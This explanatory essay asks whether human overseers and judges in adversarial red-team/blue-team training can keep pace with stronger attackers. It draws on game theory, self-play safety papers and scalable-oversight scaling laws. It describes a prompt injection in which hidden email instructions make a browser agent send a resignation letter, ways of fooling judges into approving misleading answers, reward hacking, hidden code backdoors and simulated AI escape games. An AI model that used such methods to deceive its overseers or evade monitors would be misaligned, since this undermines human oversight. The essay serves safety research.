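# Whether human overseers can keep pace with adversaries in adversarial training for alignment data

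## The question, and how attack and defence produce training data

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It learns its general abilities from an enormous body of writing, and its developers then train it further to behave as they intend, which includes answering questions, admitting ignorance, and declining to help with fraud. Training a model on an example means slightly adjusting the numbers inside it so that similar outputs become more likely. Alignment data is the material for this further training, and can consist of sample answers, labels that mark an answer as acceptable or not, comparisons between two answers, or written rules.

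Developers can produce alignment data by staging a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team tries to provoke behaviour the developers do not want, and the blue team supplies, approves or enforces the behaviour they do want. Either team can consist of people, models or both. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red teams to military war-gaming, where they thought like the enemy to expose weak points in their own side's plans. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice for simulated break-ins.

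An overseer is a human whose judgement decides what enters the data, so the method depends on overseers being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The open questions are whether people on the blue team can still produce the data they intend against attackers more capable than they are, and whether people who stake money or influence on their judgements can avoid losing what they staked.

### One round of the contest

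Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early, simple version of the loop. They built a classifier, a model that sorts messages into safe and offensive. They asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They trained a new classifier on the resulting thousand messages, then asked the workers to attack that one. Adversarial training is the general name for repeatedly training a model on the inputs that made it fail.

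A chatbot produces text where a classifier produces a verdict, so its loop needs somebody to assess the text. A full round then has five steps:

1. A red-teamer writes a prompt (the text that goes into the model) in the hope of drawing out bad behaviour.
2. The model produces a response.
3. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether the response is a failure. That settles who won the round and so sets the rewards.
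4. The verdict goes into the data as a label, or a member of the blue team writes the answer that the model should have given.
5. The developers retrain the model on the result, and the red-teamer starts again.

In an invented example, a red-teamer types, "I manage savings for retired teachers. The fund lost 12 per cent this year. Write them a reassuring letter, and don't lie." The model writes a warm letter saying that the fund has grown over ten years, its managers are experienced, and markets go up and down. Every sentence is true, but the letter never mentions the loss. An overseer, acting as judge, decides that the letter would leave a retired teacher believing something false and marks it as a failure. A colleague on the blue team then writes the letter the model should have written, with the 12 per cent loss in the first line and the ten-year record after it.

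Developers can use the corrected letter in two ways. Paired with the prompt, it is an example for the model to imitate. Paired with the original letter, it is a comparison, which is the kind of data developers usually need to train a reward model. A reward model predicts human judgements so that it can score outputs during training, when a model produces too many answers for people to read. If the overseer's verdict was wrong, the reward model will learn the error and apply it to answers that no person sees.

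After the model is retrained, the red-teamer enters the same prompt and finds the loss in the first line of the response. The red-teamer then looks for another way to get the model to obscure the loss, perhaps by giving it as a change in "net asset value per unit" in a table on page three.

### Where people stand in it

In the savings letter example, one person attacked, one judged and one wrote the intended answer. A fourth, less visible role is writing the rules that the others follow. One person can hold several of these roles at once. In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworker who attacked the classifier also decided what counted as offensive, guided only by a phrase about what would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". That works with honest attackers, but a hostile one could have submitted harmless messages as offensive and trained the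 next classifier to flag them.

Machines now fill most of these roles. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated. A count of publications does not measure how much red-teaming companies do by hand, but the shift toward automation is clear enough. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternately trained an attacker model and a defender model, with a third model as judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the evaluator in the same loop.

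People write the rules even then. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the rubrics that their judge model used to score answers. They also mixed harmless requests in with the harmful ones and rewarded the defender for answering the harmless ones helpfully. Otherwise, a defender that refused everything would have had a perfect record. To measure how much such choices matter, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only the instructions, and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five target models. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher attack success, and instructions that defined harm were associated with lower success. So a person who never sees an attack can still affect which failures are found, and therefore what the model learns.

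The judge's role is harder to automate. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk given on behalf of fellow AI researcher Stephen McAleer, Noam Brown describes a proposal to train a grader against a generator built only to fool it. The method needs a ground truth, an independent way to tell whether the generator has fooled the grader. Where there is none, developers can only hope that the grader's robustness carries over from cases where there is.

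For much alignment data, the nearest thing to a ground truth is the intended output, which is what an overseer would supply or approve on full reflection and without manipulation. Nobody can look that up. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and conclude that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and measures rather than discovering it as a fixed thing. A capable attacker can therefore target both the model and the person whose opinion defines success.

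### The exchange about Aurelius

The question took its present form in 2025 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The developers of Aurelius, a proposed market for alignment data, had announced their first white paper there and asked for criticism. They planned to pay independent participants for prompts that make models misbehave, and pay others to check and score the results.

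A commenter replied that feedback cannot be the core of alignment until somebody knows how to ensure that the people giving it respond to the right thing, even when much stronger minds can exploit them. The commenter linked to a public talk from July of that year, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, about ways good values may be at a disadvantage in competition. Austin McCaffrey, the founder of Aurelius, answered that the project's first phase would collect evidence of misbehaviour at scale from many independent sources, and was not a contest to bring out goodness.

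The commenter then asked, more sharply, whether human blue teams can "even output the things they intend to" against sufficiently strong red-teamers. If non-human red-teamers were so good at breaking models that they would also break the humans who provide the data, how could the system let those humans keep contributing and "not get their stake drained away"? (A stake is money, tokens or voting influence that a participant puts at risk on the quality of their judgements.) Without an answer, the commenter argued, the design only exchanges the AI alignment problem for an Aurelius alignment problem. The commenter favoured decentralisation and was not objecting to it. A central system can have the same weakness.

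McCaffrey accepted this account of his plan, but said that the people who write prompts and the people who judge them do not play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. He wrote that the judges in Aurelius reward whatever meets the protocol's criteria for a valuable submission, and that "adversarial" refers mostly to the struggle between prompt-writers and misaligned models.

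The correction matters because, if judges do not pay the prompt-writers' rewards, a run of brilliant attacks on models will not by itself bankrupt them. It also matters that the first phase collects failures, because it is easier to recognise a bad letter to the teachers than to write a good one. But a prompt-writer who earns money when a judge accepts a submission has a motive to get worthless submissions accepted, whoever pays. Judges can also lose when no opponent profits. According to Aurelius' *Frequently Asked Questions*, judges earn rewards for accurate scoring that agrees with the consensus, and the protocol may reduce the rank of low performers or remove them. A judge who sees through a trick that fooled all the others would therefore count as a low performer on agreement.

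Aurelius also tests judges on control cases with known answers, which would help such a judge, but only on problems that somebody has already solved. McCaffrey's reply does not answer the first half of the objection, whether people can output what they intend, because that never depended on who pays whom. In the same message he asked readers for a good way to define "valuable", so the standard the judges were to apply was still undecided.

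The commenter had said that theory seemed to offer no answer. The relevant theory is game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose a red team has two tricks, and a blue team can guard against only one at a time. If the blue team always guards against the same trick, the red team will use the other. The equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random with even odds, since neither can then do better by switching strategy. The attack then succeeds half the time, which shows that a contest can settle at an equilibrium that is bad for the defence.

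### Three different ways to lose

It is easy to run together several things that can go wrong here, and they need different remedies.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that beat the model. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf. The attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. This is an awful product failure, but it is exactly the kind of training data that adversarial training is meant to produce, because everyone can see what went wrong and what the agent should have done.

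An attack can also succeed by getting the overseer to approve something they would have rejected on full reflection. In one version of the savings letter, the loss is given as a change in net asset value per unit, in a table on page three. An overseer with forty more letters to read before lunch sees that the figure is there and approves the letter. The data now holds a misleading letter labelled as honest. Retraining makes more such letters likely, and nothing alerts anyone to the error. The red-teamer might get the same result by persuading the overseer that retired people would rather not know about the loss.

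The contest can also deplete the overseer's stake. Suppose five people judge the letter with the table. One spots the trick and marks the letter as misleading, and the other four approve it. If the system pays for agreement and uses slashing, which means confiscating stake from a participant found to have acted wrongly, the person who judged correctly loses money. If all five had approved the letter, they would all have kept their stakes and the data would have been worse. Keeping a stake is therefore not evidence of sound judgement, and some rules protect stakes better than others without making anyone harder to fool.

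### What it would mean to keep pace

On the most demanding reading, keeping pace means that the defence wins every round. Hardly anyone expects models to meet this standard. OpenAI writes that prompt injection (the kind of attack in the resignation email) is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compares it to scams and social engineering. Human overseers would have to never approve a bad answer, and people sometimes approve bad answers even without an opponent.

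On a weaker reading, overseers keep pace if the share of wrong labels in a round, *e*, stays below some fixed limit, say 2 per cent, however capable the red team becomes. In a round of 10,000 labels, that permits almost 200 mistakes. Whether that many are tolerable depends a good deal on where they fall. Mistakes scattered across every topic may do little harm, but if they all concern letters to investors, the model may learn to bury losses consistently. An attacker who can choose where to strike will prefer to concentrate the mistakes, so a limit on the average error rate protects less against an adversary than against random errors.

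On the third reading, the defence may lose a round as long as it notices and repairs the damage before too much harm follows. Adversarial training already works this way for models. Dinan and colleagues required the messages in their second round to get past the classifier they had just repaired, so that classifier scored zero on them. The next classifier, which was also trained on messages from that round, scored 64.4 out of 100 on held-out messages from the same round, on a measure that counts both missed offences and false alarms. It then scored zero on the third round's messages, which had been required to get past it. OpenAI similarly aims to find new attacks on its browser agent early, ship fixes quickly and keep making the agent harder to exploit.

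Recovery is harder for people than for models. An attacker who beats a model in the loop reports the success as part of the job. Someone who has approved a misleading letter doesn't know it, so the repair has to wait until a person or test that isn't fooled by the same trick finds the error. Where overseers lose stake for their mistakes, they also have limited time to recover. An overseer who loses a tenth of their remaining stake in each of ten rounds has about 35 per cent of it left, and if voting influence is proportional to stake, their later verdicts count for correspondingly less even if they are all right.

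## Game theory of training a defender against an attacker

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of the contest in which both teams are models and a third model is the judge. It proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, however capable the attacker is. This partly answers the commenter in the Aurelius exchange, who thought that theory had no answer. The proof is short, and what counts as "safe" in it depends entirely on the judge.

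### The theorem

The attacker's policy, $\pi_A$, is its rule for choosing prompts, and the defender's policy, $\pi_D$, is its rule for answering them. Both can involve chance. The judge gives each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1. A safe answer scores at least 0, and more if it is useful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

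$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the attacker's prompts and the defender's answers. The game is zero-sum, and the argument by Liu and colleagues relies mainly on one added assumption, that a refusal always scores 0. An answer like "I can't help with that" gets this score because it is useless but harmless.

By the theorem, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0. A defender that refuses every prompt averages 0 no matter what the attacker does, so a defender at equilibrium must average at least 0, or it would gain by switching to refusal. If some prompt, even one the attacker has never used, drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could gain by sending it every time and pushing the average below 0. Neither side can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so no such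 prompt exists.

This argument holds however intelligent the attacker is, because at equilibrium no possible prompt would give the attacker a better result, including prompts that only a more intelligent attacker could find.

### A guarantee about the judge's score

In the savings letter example, suppose the judge gives +0.5 to the misleading version, which puts the loss in a table on page three, +0.3 to the honest version because it is less reassuring, and 0 to a refusal. The misleading letter scores highest, so an equilibrium defender writes it whenever the attacker sends this request. The theorem still holds, since +0.5 is more than 0, but it guarantees only the judge's score, and a high score means safety only if the judge is right. Whether the defender can withstand a stronger attacker therefore depends on whether the judge can, which needs a separate theory when the judge is the weaker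 party.

The attacker also has no reason to expose this mistake, because the payoff is zero-sum. It loses half a point on the misleading letter, so it will look for prompts on which the defender scores lower. It gains when the judge makes the opposite error and marks a good answer as harmful. Training can therefore correct or exploit the judge's harsh errors while leaving its lenient ones unexplored. To find lenient errors, developers need an attacker that is rewarded for fooling the judge, as in the proposal Brown described, and that again requires a ground truth.

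One smaller gap is that the proof treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the defender's answers are random, the guarantee covers only their average payoff. In a game whose equilibrium average is 0, the defender could answer some unused prompt harmfully one time in three, for a payoff of −1, and usefully the other two times, for +0.5. The average would still be 0, so the attacker would have no incentive to send the prompt, but a user might still send it.

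The scoring rules that Liu and colleagues used in training also differ from those in the proof. The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its answer is harmless, and another according to whether it refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones. Developers can set the two amounts separately. If both are 1, the defender's scores are:

| Judge's label for the prompt | Harmless refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
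|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign | 0 | +2 | 0 |

A harmful answer to a prompt that the judge has labelled benign scores 0, the same as a refusal. The defender still scores higher with a harmless answer, so the rules are reasonable for training. But a score of 0 or more no longer implies that the answer was safe.

Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to training if the extra rules are constraints on what each player may do. One example they give is that the defender must not refuse benign prompts. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, which the proof uses as a fallback. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones harmlessly. But that defender would have to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and the attacker's task is to make that difficult.

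### Why training may never reach equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) found in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a game simple enough to solve by hand.

Their defender is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is positive or negative. The attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. The two sides take turns, each making the best possible reply to the other's latest move.

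The trouble comes from weak features, whose average the attacker can push past zero. In one experiment by Balcan and colleagues, such features averaged +0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second, and the attacker could shift them by 0.02. A classifier trained on clean data gives a weak feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the feature to an average of −0.01 in the first class, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift it the other way, to an average of +0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

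Yet the game does have an equilibrium, and the only classifier compatible with it gives the weak features no weight. To keep the classifier from using these features, the attacker shifts each one just far enough that it averages zero in both classes and carries no information. This shift is smaller than the largest one the attacker could make. If the attacker made the largest shift on every turn, it would leave a new pattern in the data, and the next classifier would learn it.

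The experiment had 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that indicated the right class 70 per cent of the time. When the attacker and defender took turns, the resulting classifier was right on all the clean data but had no robust accuracy, because a permitted shift could overturn any of its correct answers. Balcan and colleagues also trained a classifier directly against the worst shift for its current weights. Its clean and robust accuracy were both about 70 per cent, which is what the strong feature alone can deliver.

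They got a similar result when they trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 20 per cent for the classifier that took turns and 80 per cent for the other. The gap grew when the defender fitted the latest attack more closely. With one small training step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but with two more steps per round, the turn-taking classifier's robust accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

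### Learning from every attack so far

Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem. If the attacker plays rock, a defender trained on that attack plays paper. The attacker then switches to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper, and the defender to scissors, which loses when the attacker returns to rock. Each round of training fully fixes the last failure, but after three rounds the defender is no better off than when it started.

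Suppose instead that the defender trains on all the attacks so far. After one rock, one paper and one scissors, it has no reason to prefer any hand. Each later attack changes the proportions less, since the hundredth attack makes up only 1 per cent of the record. Game theorists call it fictitious play when each player responds to the other's whole record. In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, the proportions in the two records converge to an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is a third for each hand.

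However, the moves can keep changing, and in rock-paper-scissors an attacker who knows the defender's next hand can still beat it. The defender benefits only if it picks at random from all its past moves, so that it plays each hand a third of the time. The attacker then wins a third of the rounds whatever it does.

The outcome is better for the weak feature if the classifier trains on all past attacks. The attacker then ends up pushing the feature down three times for every time it pushes it up. Three batches averaging −0.01 and one averaging +0.03 together average zero, so the feature's weight shrinks towards zero, as it does at the equilibrium.

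Unlike a player of rock-paper-scissors, a chatbot sees its opponent's move, the prompt, before it responds. If developers could set its answer to each prompt separately, it could learn the best answer to every prompt, and the attacker and defender would not cycle through the same strategies. But all its answers depend on the same parameters, so training on new attacks can weaken its defence against old ones. This is a good reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

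In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) made early use of averaging in red-teaming. Their Red Teaming Game covers a whole conversation, so the red team can fail with its first message and succeed with a later one. They keep a population of policies, rather than one attacker and one defender, and search for the strongest mixture using fictitious play and other methods. They claim this is guaranteed to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also report that play over several rounds made the red team more aggressive and the blue team safer.

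Ma and colleagues argue that an opponent that keeps changing weakens Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people or machines optimise for it. This is plausible for an attacker that would otherwise repeat one trick against a frozen defender. But the judge in their formal model is a fixed function that returns a number between 0 and 1, so if that function is flawed, even a thousand attackers and defenders would still be optimising for the same faulty score.

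### What the zero-sum game produced in practice

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it disguises a harmful request or makes a benign one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the resulting prompt. Each role reasons in text that the other cannot see. During the game, all judgments come from a separate classifier called WildGuard rather than a person. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

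They trained five small open models this way. Before training, the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful answers to 74 per cent of the disguised harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test set; afterwards, it gave them to 37 per cent. On the adversarial prompts in another set, HarmBench, the figure fell from 13 per cent to 6. These are large improvements, but a defender at the theorem's equilibrium would give no harmful answers on either set if the judge were right.

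During training, the defender learned to give harmless answers to its own attacker almost every time, but this did not make it safe against other attackers. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans an attack over several messages, succeeded in 76 per cent of cases against the original model and 66 per cent against the trained one. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a single prompt, fell from 22 per cent to 11 per cent.

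Training against an attacker that kept learning made the defender safer on some tests than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 14-billion-parameter model, with the same extra training on ordinary conversation. The model trained on fixed attacks gave harmful answers to 51 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, against 37 per cent for the self-play version. On HarmBench the figures were 8 and 6 per cent. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to "do anything now", both versions failed about 10 per cent of the time. Self-play helped in part because an attacker trained against a frozen defender soon relies on one tactic.

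Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had merely learned to score well with WildGuard. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model again with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for testing. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 49 per cent to 44, whereas the results should have got worse if the earlier gains had been specific to WildGuard. Tests that used other judges or fixed labels also showed improvements. This is decent evidence that the defender was not exploiting the quirks of one classifier. It is weaker evidence that the judges were right, because classifiers built for the same purpose can share mistakes, and the people who wrote the definitions of harm make errors that need to be studied by experiment.

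### Giving the two sides different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against making the game zero-sum. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, they argue, it can win easily by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about real attacks.

In their system, AdvGame, the attacker's reward is more specific. The attacker earns it when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Deflecting means steering the user to related safe information. Neither model benefits from producing gibberish. The attacker and defender are separate models because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe.

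The gibberish objection may not apply to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labelled gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal, Self-RedTeam's scoring rules would give the defender the maximum score for answering a benign prompt with gibberish, and the attacker would lose. The case for or against a zero-sum game therefore depends on the judge's categories.

AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do this more reliably than they give numerical scores. They also penalise each player for drifting from its original model. They show that, with this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, assuming training can adjust the answer to each prompt independently. The defender's equilibrium policy is then the best reply to each prompt, given the judge's preferences and the penalty, so it doesn't depend on the attacker.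 The attacker matters in practice because it chooses the prompts the defender trains on.

The same mathematics gives a measure of how far a judge's bias can spread. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers answer A to answer B, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the drift penalty. At the equilibrium,

$$\frac{\text{odds of A over B in the trained model}}{\text{odds of A over B in the original model}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

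Paulus and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write the honest savings letter and the misleading one, and the judge prefers the misleading one in 60 per cent of comparisons. The judge's odds of 1.5 are then raised to the power of $1/\beta$, or 10, so the trained model writes about 58 misleading letters for every honest one. Real training only approximates this equilibrium, but a slight preference in the judge can still become a nearly consistent behaviour in the defender. This helps when the judge slightly prefers the right answer, which is why an unreliable judge can train a fairly reliable model.

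Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against Self-RedTeam on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and removed parts of AdvGame one at a time. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
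| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging over past versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with numerical scores and another learning algorithm | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam here, but its non-zero-sum rewards can't account for all of the difference. The version in the last row also has separate models and non-zero-sum rewards, yet it achieved only part of the improvement. AdvGame also used a larger judge, with 32 billion parameters compared with WildGuard's 7 billion.

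Of the three changes tested in AdvGame, removing the averaging did the most damage, followed by changing how the judge gave its verdicts and then freezing the attacker's skill. The averaging is related to fictitious play. Each player's new prompts or answers come from a running average of its recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes but doesn't keep a record of every past attack.

The results on other tests were less one-sided. PAIR succeeded against the Qwen model 45 per cent of the time before any of this training, 37 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 7 per cent after AdvGame. GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense to a reader, succeeded 23 per cent of the time after Self-RedTeam and 25 per cent after AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues had designed for attacks in natural language. Both methods also made Llama3.1-8B, the other model they trained,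 answer fewer of the benign WildJailbreak prompts that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 99 per cent to 73 after Self-RedTeam and 70 after AdvGame.

Overseers can learn the most from the run in which the judge scored one answer at a time, because a developer relying only on the judges' scores would have chosen the worse defender. That run's training curves looked better than the standard version's for both attacker and defender, but harmful answers tripled on HarmBench and rose even more on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues point out that the two sets of curves came from different judges, so their heights are not comparable. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

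## Theory of weak overseers facing stronger opponents

A judge has to be right about everything the attacker sends, because the attacker needs only one mistake to succeed. Computer security has the same imbalance, and Ross Anderson estimated its size in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

### One flaw against all of them

Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test the program for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code and dozens of PhDs, and can do 10 million hours of testing a year.

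In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs and testers find one for every thousand hours of work. In a year, Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug and Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000. Brian's bugs are 1 per cent of the total, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that they include Paddy's. Anderson overstates the defender's chances by printing 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take 100 million hours of testing. On Anderson's inputs, Brian would need a hundred years on average to find the bug that Paddy found in his first year, and by then Paddy would have found about a hundred.

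Paddy doesn't need to be clever for this to work. He has a ten-thousandth of Brian's testing time. With as much time as Brian, he would find 10,000 bugs in a year, and Brian would know of roughly 100 of them.

An overseer's equivalent of a software bug is a kind of bad answer they would approve. Red-teamers report the prompts that break the model, but nobody reports which kinds of bad answer fool the overseer.

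Anderson considers three ways out. The first is that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy would then need only a hundred times as much testing, which is still far less than Brian has. The second is that one fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might remove a whole class of memory errors. For the savings letter, a rule that any loss must appear in the first line would defeat the table on page three and many other tricks. The third is that designers could make the critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. An overseer could do something similar by answering only very narrow questions.

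Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the idea that defenders must find every flaw. Even if no bugs are removed, sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, can force an attacker to chain several flaws together, and good detection limits how long a successful attacker can stay. A second review could play the same role in a labelling system. If a trick gets past each of two reviewers one time in ten, it gets past both one time in a hundred when they fail independently, but still one time in ten when a shared blind spot makes them fail together.

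### Contests between unequal players

Anderson's model has hours of searching in it but no difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, add that. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, a skill score borrowed from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

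$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of games. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins 9.1 per cent, and one who is 800 points behind wins about 1 per cent.

Each rating applies to one task and one role, so a model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues relate these ratings to general skill, measured by Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. They assume that task skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general skill, then goes flat again when there is nothing left to learn. They checked this on a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. Once models were capable enough to find that strategy, greater general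 skill made no difference.

They then ran four games that resemble oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general skill rises | Houdini's rating as general skill rises | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
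| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden malfunction | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

The last column is projected from the fitted lines and assumes the best possible use of intermediate overseers, so a single weak Guard would do no better. Debate looks by far the safest, but its 51.7 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

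Some of the slopes also need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. This model often reused certain plots, and a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts as the person for the AI to manipulate.

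All the players were language models, including the Guards. A human Guard's rating would stay roughly the same while each new generation of models improved, so a person's chances depend on how high they start and how steeply the Houdini's line rises. If that line is flat, as in Debate and Wargames, a person who can hold their own against a weak opponent should do about as well against a strong one. If it is steep, as in Backdoor Code, the odds against the person become ten times worse with every 400 points the Houdini gains at the task. This is a more hopeful reading of the Debate result than the 51.7 per cent suggests, but Engels and colleagues tested only models of about GPT-4o's generation, so the flat line can't show how a much stronger debater would do.

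### When intermediate overseers help

Instead of directly overseeing a far stronger model, a person could oversee one that is only slightly stronger than they are. Once they trust that model, it oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate when it works better than overseeing the target directly.

Suppose that task skill rises point for point with general skill in both roles, and that the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general skill. Let $A$ be the Guard's advantage in the task, meaning how many points higher a model rates as Guard than as Houdini. With $n$ equal steps, the Houdini is ahead by $400/n-A$ points at each one. All the steps have to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

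$$P(n)=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(400/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

| Number of steps | Neither role has an advantage ($A=0$) | The Guard has a 400-point advantage ($A=400$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

When neither role has an advantage, splitting the gap into two steps raises the Guard's chance at each step from 9 per cent to 24 per cent, but the chance of winning both is only about 6 per cent. Adding more steps never helps in this case, because the Guard's chance at each one stays below 50 per cent. With a 400-point advantage, the Guard wins each of two steps 76 per cent of the time and wins both 58 per cent of the time. Using more than two steps lowers the overall chance. Even if the Guard's advantage were overwhelming, the best number of steps would be about one for every 174 points of the gap in general skill.

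Intermediate overseers help when the task already favours the overseer, and otherwise make things worse. They also move part of the oversight from the person to a model. In the two-step case with a 400-point advantage, the person's job becomes easier, but the step that a model judges has a 24 per cent chance of failure.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that they may not be. A model that fooled its overseer at the first step would itself be the overseer at the second. The chain also requires each overseen model to be trustworthy, which winning a game against it doesn't ensure. The whole chain must succeed again for each new generation, and at 58 per cent a time, the chance of five successes in a row is 6 to 7 per cent.

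### Debate as help for a weak judge

Debate is meant to give the overseer the advantage that the chain needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version in a blog post, which the website Arbital preserves as *Adversarial collaboration*. In it, an employer hires people much smarter than themselves. Team A proposes an idea, and team B tries to convince the employer that it is bad. Christiano wanted team B to be the stronger side, with more knowledge and more time to think, since a good enough idea might survive any critic.

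In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model has written a large software change. The second model claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function and defends each step. The second then picks a step that relies on a software library and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first model thinks. The first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version. The human only has to check which version is installed. This is Anderson's third way out, since the part that the human must get right has become very small.

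"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that, in principle, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between two players who play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it took longer than the age of the universe. Without a debate, the same judge can check answers that come with a short proof, and the problems with such answers make up the class NP.

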